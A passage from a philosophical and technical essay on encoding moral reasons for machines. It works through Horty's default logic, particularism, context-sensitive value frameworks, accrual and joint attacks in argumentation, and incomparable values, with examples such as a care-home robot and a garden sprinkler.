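Only the scenario {δ₂} is stable, meaning that it contains exactly what it triggers. It implies that δ₁ is out but nothing about returning the book, so the loan is not a reason to return it, as Dancy said. If we delete the theft from the facts, the only stable scenario is {δ₁}, and Nora returns the book to Sam.

A ranking can't always replace an exclusion. Suppose a designer tries to save trouble by dropping δ₂ and adding a stronger default, δ₃: if Sam stole the book from a library that is still open, Nora gives it to the library and not to Sam. Nora now does the right thing, but the loan is still a reason to return the book to Sam, and δ₃ merely outranks it. If the library then closes for good, δ₃ no longer applies and δ₁ has no rival, so Nora has to return the book to Sam, which she would have no reason to do if the designer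 had kept δ₂.

A value-based framework can go wrong in a similar way. The theft would enter it as an argument that promotes property and attacks an argument that promotes keeping one's word. For an audience that ranks keeping one's word above property, the attack fails and Sam gets the book. But how much Nora cares about keeping her word has no bearing on whether she owes a thief what he stole. ASPIC+ avoids this mistake because its undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preferences.

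### Arguing about priorities and exclusions

Horty's logic also deals with the newspaper and the cabinet minister's illness, a case that was beyond a VAF. Horty lets defaults have conclusions about priority, so an encoder can write:

- a: the illness is a private matter → do not report it.
- b: the patient is a minister → report it.
- c: the illness is unlikely to affect her work → a outranks b.
- d: she chose public office → b outranks a.
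- e: (no premise needed) → c outranks d.

Nothing opposes e, so c defeats d, which means a outranks b, and the newspaper keeps quiet. The only stable scenario is {a, c, e}. Horty's example has the same structure and concerns whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. The method moves the question to e without settling it, since somebody had to write e and the theory contains no reason for it. Still, a critic of the newspaper can now see that e is the line to dispute.

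Horty offers a counterexample to the view that an excluded reason is one whose weight has dropped to nothing, a view several philosophers have held and close to one he once proposed himself. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders her not to, and a colonel tells her to ignore the major. She should obey the captain. But if the colonel's order worked by reducing the weight of the major's order, the captain's order, which weighed less to begin with, would have been excluded too.

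But Horty gives a second case with the same form. One mathematician reports a proof of a conjecture, a more reliable one reports a disproof, and a third says that the second is too unreliable to trust. Here we should disregard the first report as well as the second, so Horty adds a rule that anything weaker than an excluded default is also excluded. An encoder can't tell from the form of the two cases which one needs the rule. She has to know whether her ranking represents authority or reliability.

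The most useful exclusions for a designer contain variables. In a case from the philosopher Joseph Raz, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. A private school would give the boy a good education, but sending him there would undermine public education. Horty represents the promise as a template that excludes every default unconnected with the son's welfare, including Colin's reason about public education. The template even covers reasons Colin hasn't thought of yet, but this can be a drawback. If he learned that the school cheats its cleaners of their wages, the template would exclude that too.

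### What is left of particularism

Horty's theory makes premise 1 true and premise 2 false. Whether the loan is a reason depends on context, but the verdict comes from rules, and a rule such as "return what you borrow" applies to any borrower and lender. A principle can therefore be general without claiming that some feature always counts the same way, so holism alone does not lead to particularism. In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) also reject this inference as either unsound or question-begging.

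A particularist can reply that the formalism only records judgements somebody has already made. Whoever wrote δ₂ knew, without relying on a rule, that theft matters to loans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an experienced judge with a competent speaker, who understands "and" in "two and two make four" and also in "And what do you think you are doing?" The speaker knows many ways the word can contribute to a sentence, and these need not share a core meaning. If cruelty works like "and", it has no standard effect that a default could state. It has a range of effects that a good judge can extend to new cases, and principles are at best an aid for people who lack this skill.

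This reply concedes that moral judgement *could* run on defaults and denies only that it has to. That weakens the philosophical claim but helps the designer little, because she needs an actual set of defaults, whereas a generalist philosopher can be content that an adequate set exists. She also can't use Dancy's answer to the worry that people without principles would be unpredictable, because it depends on trust that people have earned over a long time and a care robot has not. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* reproduces a passage in which he says we can rely on people by and large to do what is right, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without giving them principles of rationality.

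### Reasons that arrive switched on

Particularists also use defaults, to answer the objection that if any fact can be a reason in the right context, then the colour of someone's shoelaces seems to be on a level with pain, which is absurd. Dancy answers that some reasons "arrive switched on" and need something to switch them off, while others need something to switch them on. Pain would be the first kind and shoelace colour the second.

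McKeever and Ridge argue that the distinction collapses. Suppose the pain an action causes counts against it, except when the pain is part of an athletic achievement or a deserved punishment. We can say that pain is a reason by default, and that either exception defeats it. Or we can say that pain is a reason only when an enabling condition holds, namely that the pain is neither part of such an achievement nor deserved. Both descriptions cover the same facts and lead to the same verdicts, and nothing in morality makes one of them correct.

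For a machine, however, they differ whenever information is missing. A designer can write the rule about loans in two ways:

- *As an exception:* return the book to the lender unless the record shows that he stole it.
- *As a condition:* return the book to the lender if the record shows that he owns it.

When the record has nothing about where the book came from, the book goes back to Sam under the first rule, while the second gives no reason to return it. The two rules give the same result when all the facts are known. The designer has to choose between them based on how often lenders turn out to be thieves and which mistake would be worse.

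McKeever and Ridge accept default reasons in a modest sense. A consideration is a default reason if the people in a conversation take it for granted that it counts, and what they take for granted depends on where they live. McKeever and Ridge imagine intelligent creatures with shells like crabs, who hardly ever feel pain except in athletic competition. If pain in competition counts in favour of an activity, these creatures probably wouldn't assume that pain counts against one.

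*Particularism and Default Reasons* (Väyrynen 2004) describes a "Nasty World" where trickery and coercion lie behind most promises. A promise there is still a reason to do as promised unless something undermines it. But people there should not presume that a given promise is a reason, because something usually does undermine it. Väyrynen therefore distinguishes what is a reason unless undermined from what we may assume is a reason until we learn otherwise. Horty's arrow represents both. A robot that moved from an honest town to the Nasty World would need different defaults, even though morality is the same in both places.

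The generalists McKeever and Ridge deny that shoelace colour can ever be a reason in its own right. They think it matters only through something else, such as a promise to wear red laces. This keeps the list of basic reasons short, and they observe that codifying morality looks much more plausible if that list is finite and manageable. But it does not shorten the list of exceptions. Their "default principles" are hedged, as *Principled Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, and somebody has to spell out the hedges.

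Väyrynen suggests that a principle's hedges come from the value it rests on. On his account, a principle links a fact to an action only under certain conditions, and the value explains both the link and the conditions. For example, many egalitarians think we have a reason to help people who are worse off than others, unless they are worse off through their own choice. Fairness would explain this exception, because a disadvantage that someone chose is not unfair.

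This account handles Nora's case better than δ₂ does. Suppose Sam didn't steal the library's book but found it on a bus and kept it. Nothing excludes δ₁, so the book goes back to Sam. Nora can see that this is a mistake without consulting a list if the point of returning loans is to respect the owner, though perhaps it isn't a mistake if the point is to keep one's word. Väyrynen leaves the choice of underlying value to moral theory. He grants that the conditions that can undermine a reason are open-ended but denies that they are therefore indefinite, because an informative account of them need not be a finite list. A program using such an account would have to check whether an act respects the owner, which may be as hard to reduce to conditions as dignity was.

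### A garden sprinkler in dry weather and in rain

McKinlay and colleagues' framework, CAVA, builds context into the encoding. A designer starts with abstract values and links each one to features, which are things a machine can measure. She lists the machine's options and records what each option does to each feature. She also specifies which states of a feature are better for a value, and which values take priority over others.

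A context consists of a set of conditions and a list of changes to this model. When all the conditions hold, the context is active and its changes take effect. These changes can add or remove any element, including values and priorities. The default context has no conditions, so it is always active. If two active contexts conflict, the more specific one takes precedence, meaning the one whose conditions include all the other's and at least one more.

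In CAVA's running example, a sprinkler serves two values. *Functioning* is better served if the garden is watered, and *conservation* if the sprinkler uses no water. The default context ranks functioning above conservation. Each argument supports an option based on how that option affects a feature and, through the feature, a value. Two options and two values give four arguments. An argument is acceptable if it attacks everything that attacks it.

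In dry weather, the garden gets watered only if the sprinkler is on. The argument from functioning for turning it on therefore beats the argument from functioning for leaving it off. It also beats the argument from conservation for leaving it off, because functioning ranks above conservation. No argument beats it, so the sprinkler goes on.

The rain context applies whenever it is raining. It records that the garden gets watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and it removes the ranking of functioning above conservation.

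| Argument | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Turn it on, for functioning | Accepted | Accepted |
| Leave it off, for functioning | Rejected | Accepted |
| Turn it on, for conservation | Rejected | Rejected |
| Leave it off, for conservation | Rejected | Accepted |

In the rain, each option has at least one acceptable argument. The sprinkler stays off because leaving it off has an acceptable argument for each of the two values, while turning it on has one only for functioning.

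The second change, removing the ranking, is easy to overlook. Suppose the designer recorded that rain waters the garden but left the ranking in place. Both arguments from functioning would survive, since the garden gets wet either way. Each would attack the argument from conservation for leaving the sprinkler off, which could not attack back because conservation ranks lower. The two options would tie, and the framework would give no reason to save water even though running the sprinkler achieved nothing. In CAVA a higher value can override a lower one even when the higher value favors neither option, so the designer has to foresee each context in which the ranking should be removed.

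The example is a mild case of holism. The fact that the sprinkler would water the garden is a reason to turn it on in dry weather but makes no difference in the rain. A generalist would say the real reason was always that the garden would otherwise stay dry. CAVA can also represent stronger cases. For example, a context for waterlogged soil could reverse the preference about watering, so that the same fact would count against turning the sprinkler on.

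### When contexts clash

The specificity rule often gives no answer. Suppose the designer writes one context for heatwaves, which ranks functioning first, and another for hosepipe bans, which ranks conservation first. When a heatwave and a hosepipe ban coincide, both contexts are active. Neither context's conditions include the other's, so CAVA does not define how to combine the two contexts, and without a combined model there are no arguments to evaluate.

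Adding a third context for a heatwave during a ban doesn't fix this by itself. The definitions require one context in every conflicting pair to be more specific than the other, and the first two contexts still break that rule. The designer also has to rewrite their conditions so that they never hold together, for example as "heatwave and no ban". Ten independent conditions give 1,024 combinations, and in the worst case each would need its own entry.

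Even when the rule gives an answer, the answer may be wrong. Suppose the owner adds a context that turns the sprinkler on whenever there is a ban and he has pressed the override button. This context is more specific than the one for the ban, so it takes priority, though a householder has no authority to lift a ban. Horty lists specificity as one of several sources of priority, along with reliability, authority and our own reasoning. In his logic, the water company's default could outrank the owner's.

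If nothing ranks the two defaults, Horty's logic yields two stable scenarios, one with the sprinkler on and one with it off. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both support. That works for beliefs, but Thomason (2012), in a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, remarks that it does not suit an agent choosing between plans, because what the plans have in common may not be a coherent plan. Here they have nothing in common, so the sprinkler stays off, as the ban required, even though neither argument has defeated the other.

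### Contexts the machine cannot see and exceptions nobody listed

A machine can respond to a context only if it can detect that context. In CAVA, each condition is either true or false, with no value for "unknown", so an unrecorded theft is treated the same as no theft. Similarly, in Horty's logic, δ₂ has no effect unless the facts imply that Sam stole the book.

A designer can use visible signs instead. A library stamp inside the cover suggests theft, so she adds a default from the stamp to Out(δ₁). But libraries also sell off old stock, so she adds a second default, from a stamp reading "withdrawn", that excludes the first. Horty's logic handles such chains easily. In his example, one drug makes everything look red, which excludes the evidence of the eyes, and an antidote excludes that exclusion. However, the chain is only as reliable as the signs, and some contexts leave none. For example,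 nothing on the page shows whether Nora agreed to the loan under pressure.

Unlisted exceptions are the harder problem, because better sensors do not help. Suppose there is a wedding in the garden on a dry day, and the sprinkler turns on and soaks the guests. It has followed its model perfectly, and its explanation is clear. The lawn was dry, and functioning ranks above conservation. But the model has no feature for people on the lawn, and no value that would make their presence a reason not to water. CAVA allows a context to add both, but somebody has to write that context beforehand.

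Even an exception that the designer foresees can be incomplete. Suppose the library later gives Sam the stolen book as a gift. The designer adds a default from the gift to Out(δ₂), so δ₁ is no longer excluded and Nora again has a reason to return the book to Sam. But if δ₃ is also in the theory, it still gives her a reason to give the book to the library, because the designer excluded only one of the two consequences of the theft. Unless the designer has ranked δ₁ and δ₃, the theory now has two stable scenarios. Designers must therefore check every new exception against every default that relies on the same fact.

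Testing on past cases will not reliably reveal the gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that holism is a claim about what is possible. A consideration that has counted the same way in every case so far could still count differently in another.

When a failure comes to light, the designer has to decide whether it was an exception to a good default or evidence that the default was wrong. The soaked wedding, for example, might show that sprinklers should never run without checking for people. Thomason points out that we have a good account of how evidence changes probabilities, but that a default is not a probability, even a very high one. In 2012 he was not sure that anyone could explain how to tell an exception to a default from evidence against it. Researchers have since built agents that learn theories like Horty's from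 feedback, but the feedback comes after the harm is done.

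## Reasons that act together

A carer who talks over Ines at lunch is being a little rude, and so is a carer who picks her blouse without asking. If the same carer does both every day and also refers to her as "room twelve", he is humiliating her, though none of these acts alone would justify that word. Each act counts against the carer, but their force lies mainly in the combination. This differs from the loan, which changed from a reason on one side to a reason on the other when the book turned out to be stolen. A plain argumentation framework cannot easily represent the combined force because each attack runs from one argument to one other, so several arguments that are too weak to attack alone cannot attack together.

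The philosopher G. E. Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities in *Principia Ethica* (1903). The value of such a whole differs from the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples, such as a knife and fork that are far more useful as a pair, and tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. A moral example is a man watching a stranger suffer. Pleasure is usually good, so if values simply added up, the scene would be better if the man enjoyed it, but most people would say it is worse.

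In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticises a similar assumption in arguments about what people may do. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In James Rachels's example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. But this follows only if the difference would have the same effect in every other case. It may matter a great deal when the motives are decent, even if it doesn't matter when they are this bad. A designer takes the same risk when she sets the weight of a consideration from one case and uses it in all the others.

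### Why adding weights fails

Suppose the care-home robot must decide whether to tell Ines's doctor about a fall she would rather keep to herself. The numbers here are invented. Her privacy weighs 5 against telling, and the robot tells the doctor if the reasons for telling add up to more than 5. Seeing her fall weighs 3, her daughter reporting a fall also weighs 3, and Ines having just started a new sleeping pill weighs 1.

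| Reasons for telling | Sum of the weights | What a careful nurse might say |
|---|---|---|
| The robot saw the fall, and the pill is new | 4, so keep quiet | 8, so tell, because the pill may have caused the fall |
| The robot saw the fall, and the daughter reports it | 6, so tell | 3, so keep quiet, because this is the same fall twice |

Adding the weights gives a total that is too low in one case and too high in the other. The designer could fix both decisions by raising the pill's weight to 3 and lowering the weight of the daughter's report to 1. But then a new pill would count as much as a fall, and the daughter's report would count for little even when the robot had seen nothing. Calculating a reward by counting accepted arguments has the same weakness, since it gives each one a weight of 1.

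Sometimes no weights given to individual reasons can capture their combined effect. Prakken's *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* describes a runner with two reasons not to go jogging, heat and rain. The combination may be less unpleasant than either alone, which makes it a weaker reason to stay in. Another runner may enjoy the combination so much that it becomes a reason to go.

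Suppose this second runner goes out in ordinary weather and when it is both hot and raining, but stays in when it is only hot or only raining. Let *w* be the weight against jogging on an ordinary day, *h* and *r* the amounts that heat and rain add, and *t* the level at which she stays in. Her choices on the first three kinds of day require:

- ordinary weather: *w* < *t*
- heat only: *w* + *h* ≥ *t*
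- rain only: *w* + *r* ≥ *t*

Adding the last two lines gives 2*w* + *h* + *r* ≥ 2*t*, so *w* + *h* + *r* ≥ 2*t* − *w*. The right-hand side is greater than *t* because *w* is less than *t*. So any weights that keep her inside on hot days and on rainy days also keep her inside on days that are both hot and rainy, which is the wrong answer.

Fairness often follows the same pattern. Giving a present to only one of the twins is unfair, whichever twin gets it, but giving presents to both or neither is fine. The same proof shows that no pair of weights for "the first twin gets a present" and "the second twin gets a present" can produce these judgements.

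### Combining reasons before comparing them

Prakken's subject is accrual, the combining of several reasons for the same conclusion into one overall strength. He proposes three principles that any account of it should satisfy:

- *A combination is sometimes weaker than its parts.* In general, therefore, nobody can calculate its strength from theirs.
- *A combination replaces its parts.* Suppose the first runner decides that two days without exercise outweigh the heat and rain together. The rain cannot then defeat that decision by itself.
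- *Flawed reasons stay out.* If the window is wet only because someone has been cooking, there is no rain to combine with the heat.

A designer can satisfy all three by writing a rule for every combination. For the second runner, she would write that heat is a reason to stay in, that rain is a reason to stay in, and that heat and rain together are a reason to go. She would then make rain an exception to the rule about heat, and heat an exception to the rule about rain.

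Replacing rules about individual reasons with a rule about their combination becomes awkward when people can challenge the individual reasons. Suppose two witnesses say the same thing, so a rule about their joint testimony replaces the rules about each of them. If one witness proves unreliable, an exception to the rule about his own testimony has no effect, because the joint rule has already replaced it. The designer has to repeat the exception for every group of witnesses that includes him.

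Prakken therefore suggests discarding the flawed reasons first, combining the rest, and then comparing the two sides. His original model built a separate argument for each subset of the reasons, so the number of arguments could grow exponentially. *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken, 2019) avoids this by collecting the arguments for a conclusion into sets and comparing the sets.

One of his examples is a Dutch bill to impose minimum sentences on people who repeatedly commit serious crimes. Its supporters say it will reduce crime, answer the public's call for harsher sentences, and underline social norms. Its opponents say it will damage relations between judges and legislators, and force judges to punish less serious cases severely. Suppose counterarguments show that the bill won't reduce crime and that answering the public's call isn't good. That leaves one reason for the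 bill and two against it, so the bill is bad if the side with more reasons wins.

Prakken ranks the sets by size only to keep the illustration simple. His model allows any ranking, so somebody has to supply one. Three reasons can form seven non-empty sets and two can form three, which makes 21 possible comparisons for a single bill. One statement can settle many of these comparisons, for example that any set containing a certain reason beats any selection from certain others. But whoever writes it needs to know that no combination is an exception.

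### Three promises and time for two

Some combinations of reasons are hard to encode even when the reasons are equally strong. Suppose Nora has promised to visit Ana, Ben and Cleo this afternoon. The promises are equally serious, and she has time for any two visits but not all three. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the arguments for keeping the promises to Ana, Ben and Cleo. A good encoding would have exactly three preferred extensions, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, one for each way of keeping as many promises as she can.

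The obvious graphs all fail:

| Attacks in the graph | Preferred extensions | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | {a, b, c} | Nora doesn't have time |
| *a* and *b* attack each other | {a, c}, {b, c} | Cleo always gets a visit |
| Every promise attacks the other two | {a}, {b}, {c} | Nora breaks a promise she could have kept |

No other graph over these three arguments works either. Dunne, Dvořák and colleagues (2015), in *Characteristics of Multiple Viewpoints in Abstract Argumentation*, explain why with an example of the same form. An extension cannot contain both an argument and its attacker, so if {a, b} is an extension, neither *a* nor *b* attacks itself or the other. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the graph can have no attacks. But then its only preferred extension is {a, b, c}.

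Ranking the promises would not help, because a ranking only removes attacks and leaves another plain graph over the same three arguments.

Adding further arguments does not help if none of them is ever accepted. Dunne and colleagues prove that the union of any two different preferred extensions must contain two arguments that never appear together in any extension. Suppose instead that {a, b} and {b, c} are preferred extensions, and that a and c appear together in some other extension. Each of the two sets attacks every argument that attacks its members, so {a, b, c} does too. It is also free of conflict, because each pair of its arguments appears together in some extension. So {a, b, c} is admissible, and {a, b} cannot be a preferred extension because a larger admissible set contains it.

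Plain graphs can still offer several options when the conflicts are between pairs. Suppose Nora has made four promises, *a* to *d*, and the only clashes are *a* with *d* and *b* with *c*. Mutual attacks within each pair give exactly the right combinations: {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. Dunne and colleagues show that, given a list of acceptable combinations, a program can check in polynomial time whether some plain graph has exactly those combinations as its preferred extensions.

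### Letting arguments attack together

In *A generalization of Dung's Abstract Framework for Argumentation*, Nielsen and Parsons let a set of arguments attack a single argument. In their example, Jack finds a nail in his antique coffee table. "Joe does not like Jack" and "there is a nail in Jack's table" together attack the claim that Joe did not hammer the nail in, but neither attacks it alone.

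The other definitions change very little. A set attacks an argument if the whole set or some part of it appears in the list of attacks on that argument. To defend an argument from a joint attack, it is enough to attack one of the attackers. Nora's problem then needs three attacks:

- {a, b} attacks *c*
- {a, c} attacks *b*
- {b, c} attacks *a*

The set {a, b} is conflict-free because every attack on *a* or *b* needs *c*. The set also defends both its members by attacking *c*. The same holds for the other two pairs, while {a, b, c} attacks itself, so the preferred extensions are the three pairs. The grounded extension is empty, so a cautious machine would accept none of the promises, and a less cautious one would still have to pick a pair.

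A single joint attack is enough to prevent a set of arguments from being accepted all at once, as Nielsen and Parsons point out. But if the designer enters only the attack from {a, b} on *c*, then {a, b} becomes the only preferred extension and Cleo never gets a visit. Bikakis, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attacks and Accrual in Argumentation Frameworks*, treat the three friends alike by using three attacks, one on each member of the set.

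Dvořák, Fandinno and Woltran (2018), in *On the Expressive Power of Collective Attacks*, prove that for any finite, non-empty list of finite sets of arguments in which no set contains another, some framework with joint attacks has exactly those sets as its preferred extensions. In one such framework, each set on the list attacks every argument outside it. However, the attacking groups may have to be large. If Nora had four promises and time for any three, attacks by pairs would not be enough, because any such attack would rule out three promises that she can keep together.

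This is a powerful result, but the construction starts from a finished list of acceptable sets. A designer who uses it this way has made another lookup table, like the one that matched every recorded judgement about dignity. In Nora's case, the attacks also have a reason, which is that three visits don't fit into one afternoon. The designer can use that reason to work out what should happen if Ana lives next door to Ben.

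### What helper arguments can do

A plain graph can represent Nora's choice if it includes extra arguments that are sometimes accepted. Caminada and Vesic, in *On extended conflict-freeness in argumentation*, add a helper argument for each member of a conflict. One helper here would be "Nora is visiting Ana and Ben, so she cannot visit Cleo". Each helper attacks the other two helpers and the promise it rules out. The graph then has three preferred extensions, each with two promises and one helper, so ignoring the helpers leaves the three correct pairs of promises. This does not contradict the proof by Dunne and colleagues, because the helpers, unlike the promises, never appear together in an extension.

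Suppose Cleo releases Nora from her promise. The argument "Cleo has released her" attacks *c*, and Nora should visit Ana and Ben. But two helpers assume a visit to Cleo, so the designer must make the release attack them too. If the designer forgets, the graph has two further preferred extensions, one in which Nora visits only Ana and one in which she visits only Ben, even though she has time for both. With joint attacks, the release needs to attack only *c*, because both joint attacks that depend on *c* then fail.

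Nielsen and Parsons similarly object to another workaround, joining two arguments with "and". If someone refutes "Joe does not like Jack" but nothing attacks the joined argument, the framework rejects "Joe does not like Jack" but still accepts "Joe does not like Jack and there is a nail in the table".

Programs can add the helpers and their attacks automatically. Caminada and Vesic give a recipe, but it takes the list of conflicts as given, and they say that finding the conflicts is impossible at the abstract level. ASPIC, the forerunner of ASPIC+, can build the helpers and their attacks from strict rules such as "if she visits Ana and Ben, she does not visit Cleo". How much the framework grows depends on the method. Bikakis and colleagues describe one translation that creates an argument for every non-empty set of the original arguments, so ten arguments become 1,023. Other translations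 produce much smaller frameworks when there are few joint attacks.

Joint attacks also do not solve the jogging problem. If heat alone attacks the argument for jogging, then by definition any set containing heat attacks it too, including heat with rain. Joint attacks can represent reasons that work only together, but to represent reasons that cancel each other, a designer still needs exceptions like those in Prakken's rules.

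### Giving arguments degrees of strength

Gradual semantics replace the verdict "accepted" or "rejected" with a score. In one common formula, an argument with no attackers scores 1, and any other argument scores 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' scores. Weak objections can therefore add up. One unattacked objection lowers an argument's score to 1/2, two lower it to 1/3, and nine lower it to 1/10. This handles the carer who is slightly rude in many ways better than a plain graph does.

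But it gives the wrong result for the second runner. Jogging scores 1/2 in the heat and 1/3 when it is also raining, although she prefers the combination. According to Bikakis and colleagues, these methods generally make an argument weaker as the set of its attackers grows, which conflicts with Prakken's principle that a combination is sometimes weaker than its parts.

The formula doesn't help Nora either. If her three promises all attack one another, each scores 1/2. The scores are fair, but they don't show that she can keep two of the promises but not all three.

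Weighted frameworks handle the promises better. They give each attack a numerical weight, and in one version the designer may disregard attacks whose combined weight is within a fixed limit. If each of the six attacks among the promises has a weight of 1 and the limit is 2, disregarding the two attacks between *a* and *b* makes {a, b} acceptable. The same works for the other pairs, but {a, b, c} would require disregarding all six attacks, so the largest acceptable sets are the three pairs. However, the limit applies to attacks anywhere in the graph, so if the news that Ben has flu attacks *b* with a weight of 2, Nora can disregard the flu instead.

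A designer can also write her own formula, with an extra term for heat and rain together. That solves the jogging case, and a similar term solves the case of the twins. There is no general obstacle to representing such interactions with numbers. However, someone must already know how the two facts interact in order to write the extra term.

### Combinations nobody entered

Ten reasons form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each further reason roughly doubles that total. A designer doesn't have to examine them all, because most combinations are of no special interest and she can let the reasons add up unless she has entered an exception. Prakken suggests a similar default as future work, that more reasons make a stronger case. But somebody has to notice the combinations for which the default is wrong. The robot's designer might consider falls, sleeping pills and privacy separately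 and never think about a fall in the week of a new pill.

Testing the reasons one at a time won't reveal the omission, and testing every pair can miss an effect that needs three, as with Nora's promises, where each pair is harmless. A designer could instead ask nurses which combinations of facts change their minds. This would probably find common interactions quickly and rare ones slowly, if at all.

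Judgements about a whole relationship raise a further difficulty, because what each fact contributes depends partly on the judgement it is supposed to support. Suppose Ines's son Paul visits every Sunday, pays for her room, and never mentions her illness. When we judge whether he treats her well, his silence may be tact if he is shy and devoted, or coldness if he is only doing his duty. We therefore can't start with a list of separate reasons, each with its own strength, and combine them to reach the judgement. The same is true of many judgements about a person's character, or about whether a decision fits the life that person has led.

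An argumentation framework can still represent some of this. It can include both readings of Paul's silence, let them attack each other, and link each to a view of the relationship. This would produce two preferred extensions, one with a devoted son and the other with a dutiful son. Someone who knows the family might choose the one that better fits forty years of history, without being able to break that fit down into separate arguments.

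A defender of argumentation can reply that people do give reasons for such judgements. If Ines says that Paul is a devoted son, she can mention the night he drove six hours to reach her, and her sister can answer that he left before breakfast. An argument can defend a judgement without reproducing the thinking that led to it. This reply is convincing for public justification, and a machine that could exchange such reasons about Paul would be much better than one that only announced a verdict.

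But the two sisters could agree about every incident and still disagree about Paul. A designer can enter "Paul is devoted to her" as a single argument and let people challenge the incidents offered in its support. If they refute two of the seven incidents, someone who knows Paul has to decide whether the judgement still stands, unless the designer has entered an answer for the case where those two are refuted.

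## Values that cannot be ranked

Nora can train as a solicitor or as a violinist. She has thought hard about the pay, the hours and the kind of person each job would make her, and she judges neither career better. A designer who had to enter her values in a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) might treat security and creativity as equal. That would probably be a mistake, but a VAF has no way to record that two values are neither equal nor ranked one above the other.

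### Why "neither is better" does not mean "equal"

Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. People can often compare them anyway. No unit measures both friendship and comfort, but keeping a close friend is better than getting a slightly softer chair. Incomparability is a stronger claim. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison between them holds.

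The philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for such cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and a version of it is now known as the small-improvement argument. Suppose the law firm raises its offer by £500 a year. Call the original job L, the better-paid one L+, and the violin V:

1. Neither L nor V is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than V.
4. If L and V were equal, anything better than L would also be better than V.
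5. So L and V are not equal.

Premise 3 seems right because £500 doesn't settle how Nora should spend her life. If the careers had been exactly equal, one extra pound would have settled it, as a penny off settles the choice between two identical tins of beans. Scoring the options does not help. If "neither is better" meant that two options had the same score, L, V and L+ would all need the same score, but premise 2 requires L+ to score more than L.

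One objection is that L+ may really be better than V and Nora doesn't know enough to tell. The philosopher Ruth Chang answers with cases in which the chooser's judgment is hard to dispute. Someone may find that neither coffee nor tea tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what further fact she could be missing.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, so either is reasonable and Nora simply chooses. John Broome's "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) suggests that "better than" is vague here, as "bald" is. If so, it is neither true nor false that L+ is better than V, and premise 3 is not strictly true. As the firm raises its offer, "the law is better" would change from false to true without a sharp boundary.

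Chang thinks the options are comparable by a fourth relation, beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad painter, who could be improved in small steps until he is nearly as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that no such step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Her argument resembles the paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, and those who explain such cases by vagueness can say that it fails for the same reason.

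### An unranked pair in a VAF

All these views allow Nora to take either job, but they suggest different things for a machine to do next. If the options are equal, it can toss a coin. If it lacks information, it should look for some. If the options are on a par, there may be nothing left to find out, but the choice may still matter a great deal.

A VAF treats all three situations alike because, as Bench-Capon notes, an attack succeeds whenever the audience has no preference. Suppose the care-home robot has an argument from health for telling Ines's doctor about her fall, and an argument from privacy for keeping quiet. The result depends on which attacks the designer draws:

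| Attacks in the graph | Health ranked first | Privacy ranked first | Unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping quiet attacks telling | Both accepted | Keep quiet | Keep quiet |
| Telling attacks keeping quiet | Tell | Both accepted | Tell |
| Each attacks the other | Tell | Keep quiet | Two preferred extensions, one for each |

With a one-way attack, leaving the values unranked has the same effect as ranking the attacker's value first. A designer who thinks she has left the question open has therefore settled it by choosing which argument attacks the other. A one-way attack can also leave both arguments accepted, which doesn't help because the robot cannot both tell the doctor and keep quiet. Arguments for rival actions should therefore attack each other. An unranked pair then produces two preferred extensions and an empty grounded extension, whether the values are equal, on a par or unexamined.

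Some versions of the theory exclude unranked values. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) requires every audience to have a linear order, in which one of any two values must rank higher and ties are not allowed.

Omitting the ranking does not give a neutral result that every audience could share. In the insulin case with arguments A to D, Hal's plea survives whether the audience ranks life or property higher, but fails if the audience ranks neither above the other. Argument B, the claim about Carla's property rights, survives without a ranking but fails for an audience that puts property first.

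### Recording a small improvement

Suppose a careers program has an argument for each of L, L+ and V, and each argument attacks the other two because Nora can take only one job. L and L+ promote security, while V promotes creativity. Without a ranking of these values, there are three preferred extensions, {L}, {L+} and {V}. The program would therefore offer Nora L, even though L+ is the same legal job with £500 more pay. It ignores the difference in pay because both arguments are labelled "security", and the label doesn't record how much security each job provides.

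A designer can recover it by splitting security into two values, "security" and "security with £500 more". She ranks the second above the first and leaves creativity unranked against both. L's attack on L+ now fails, so L has no defence against L+, and the preferred extensions are {L+} and {V}, which is the right result. If the two original careers had been equal, she would also rank "security with £500 more" above creativity, which would leave only {L+}. A partial order can therefore distinguish parity from equality, but only when the graph includes a third option such as L+.

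A linear order could not preserve this, because it would have to put creativity above both kinds of security, below both, or between them. If creativity went between them, £500 would decide Nora's career. If every possible salary had its own value, a linear order would put an exact price on her music, unless it ranked music above or below all those values.

Splitting values soon becomes tedious, since each level of pay, risk or privacy would need its own value. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon mention an alternative as future work, in which an argument could resist an attacker that promotes the same value by promoting it to a greater degree. This would separate L+ from L without adding a value, though someone would still have to compare degrees of different values.

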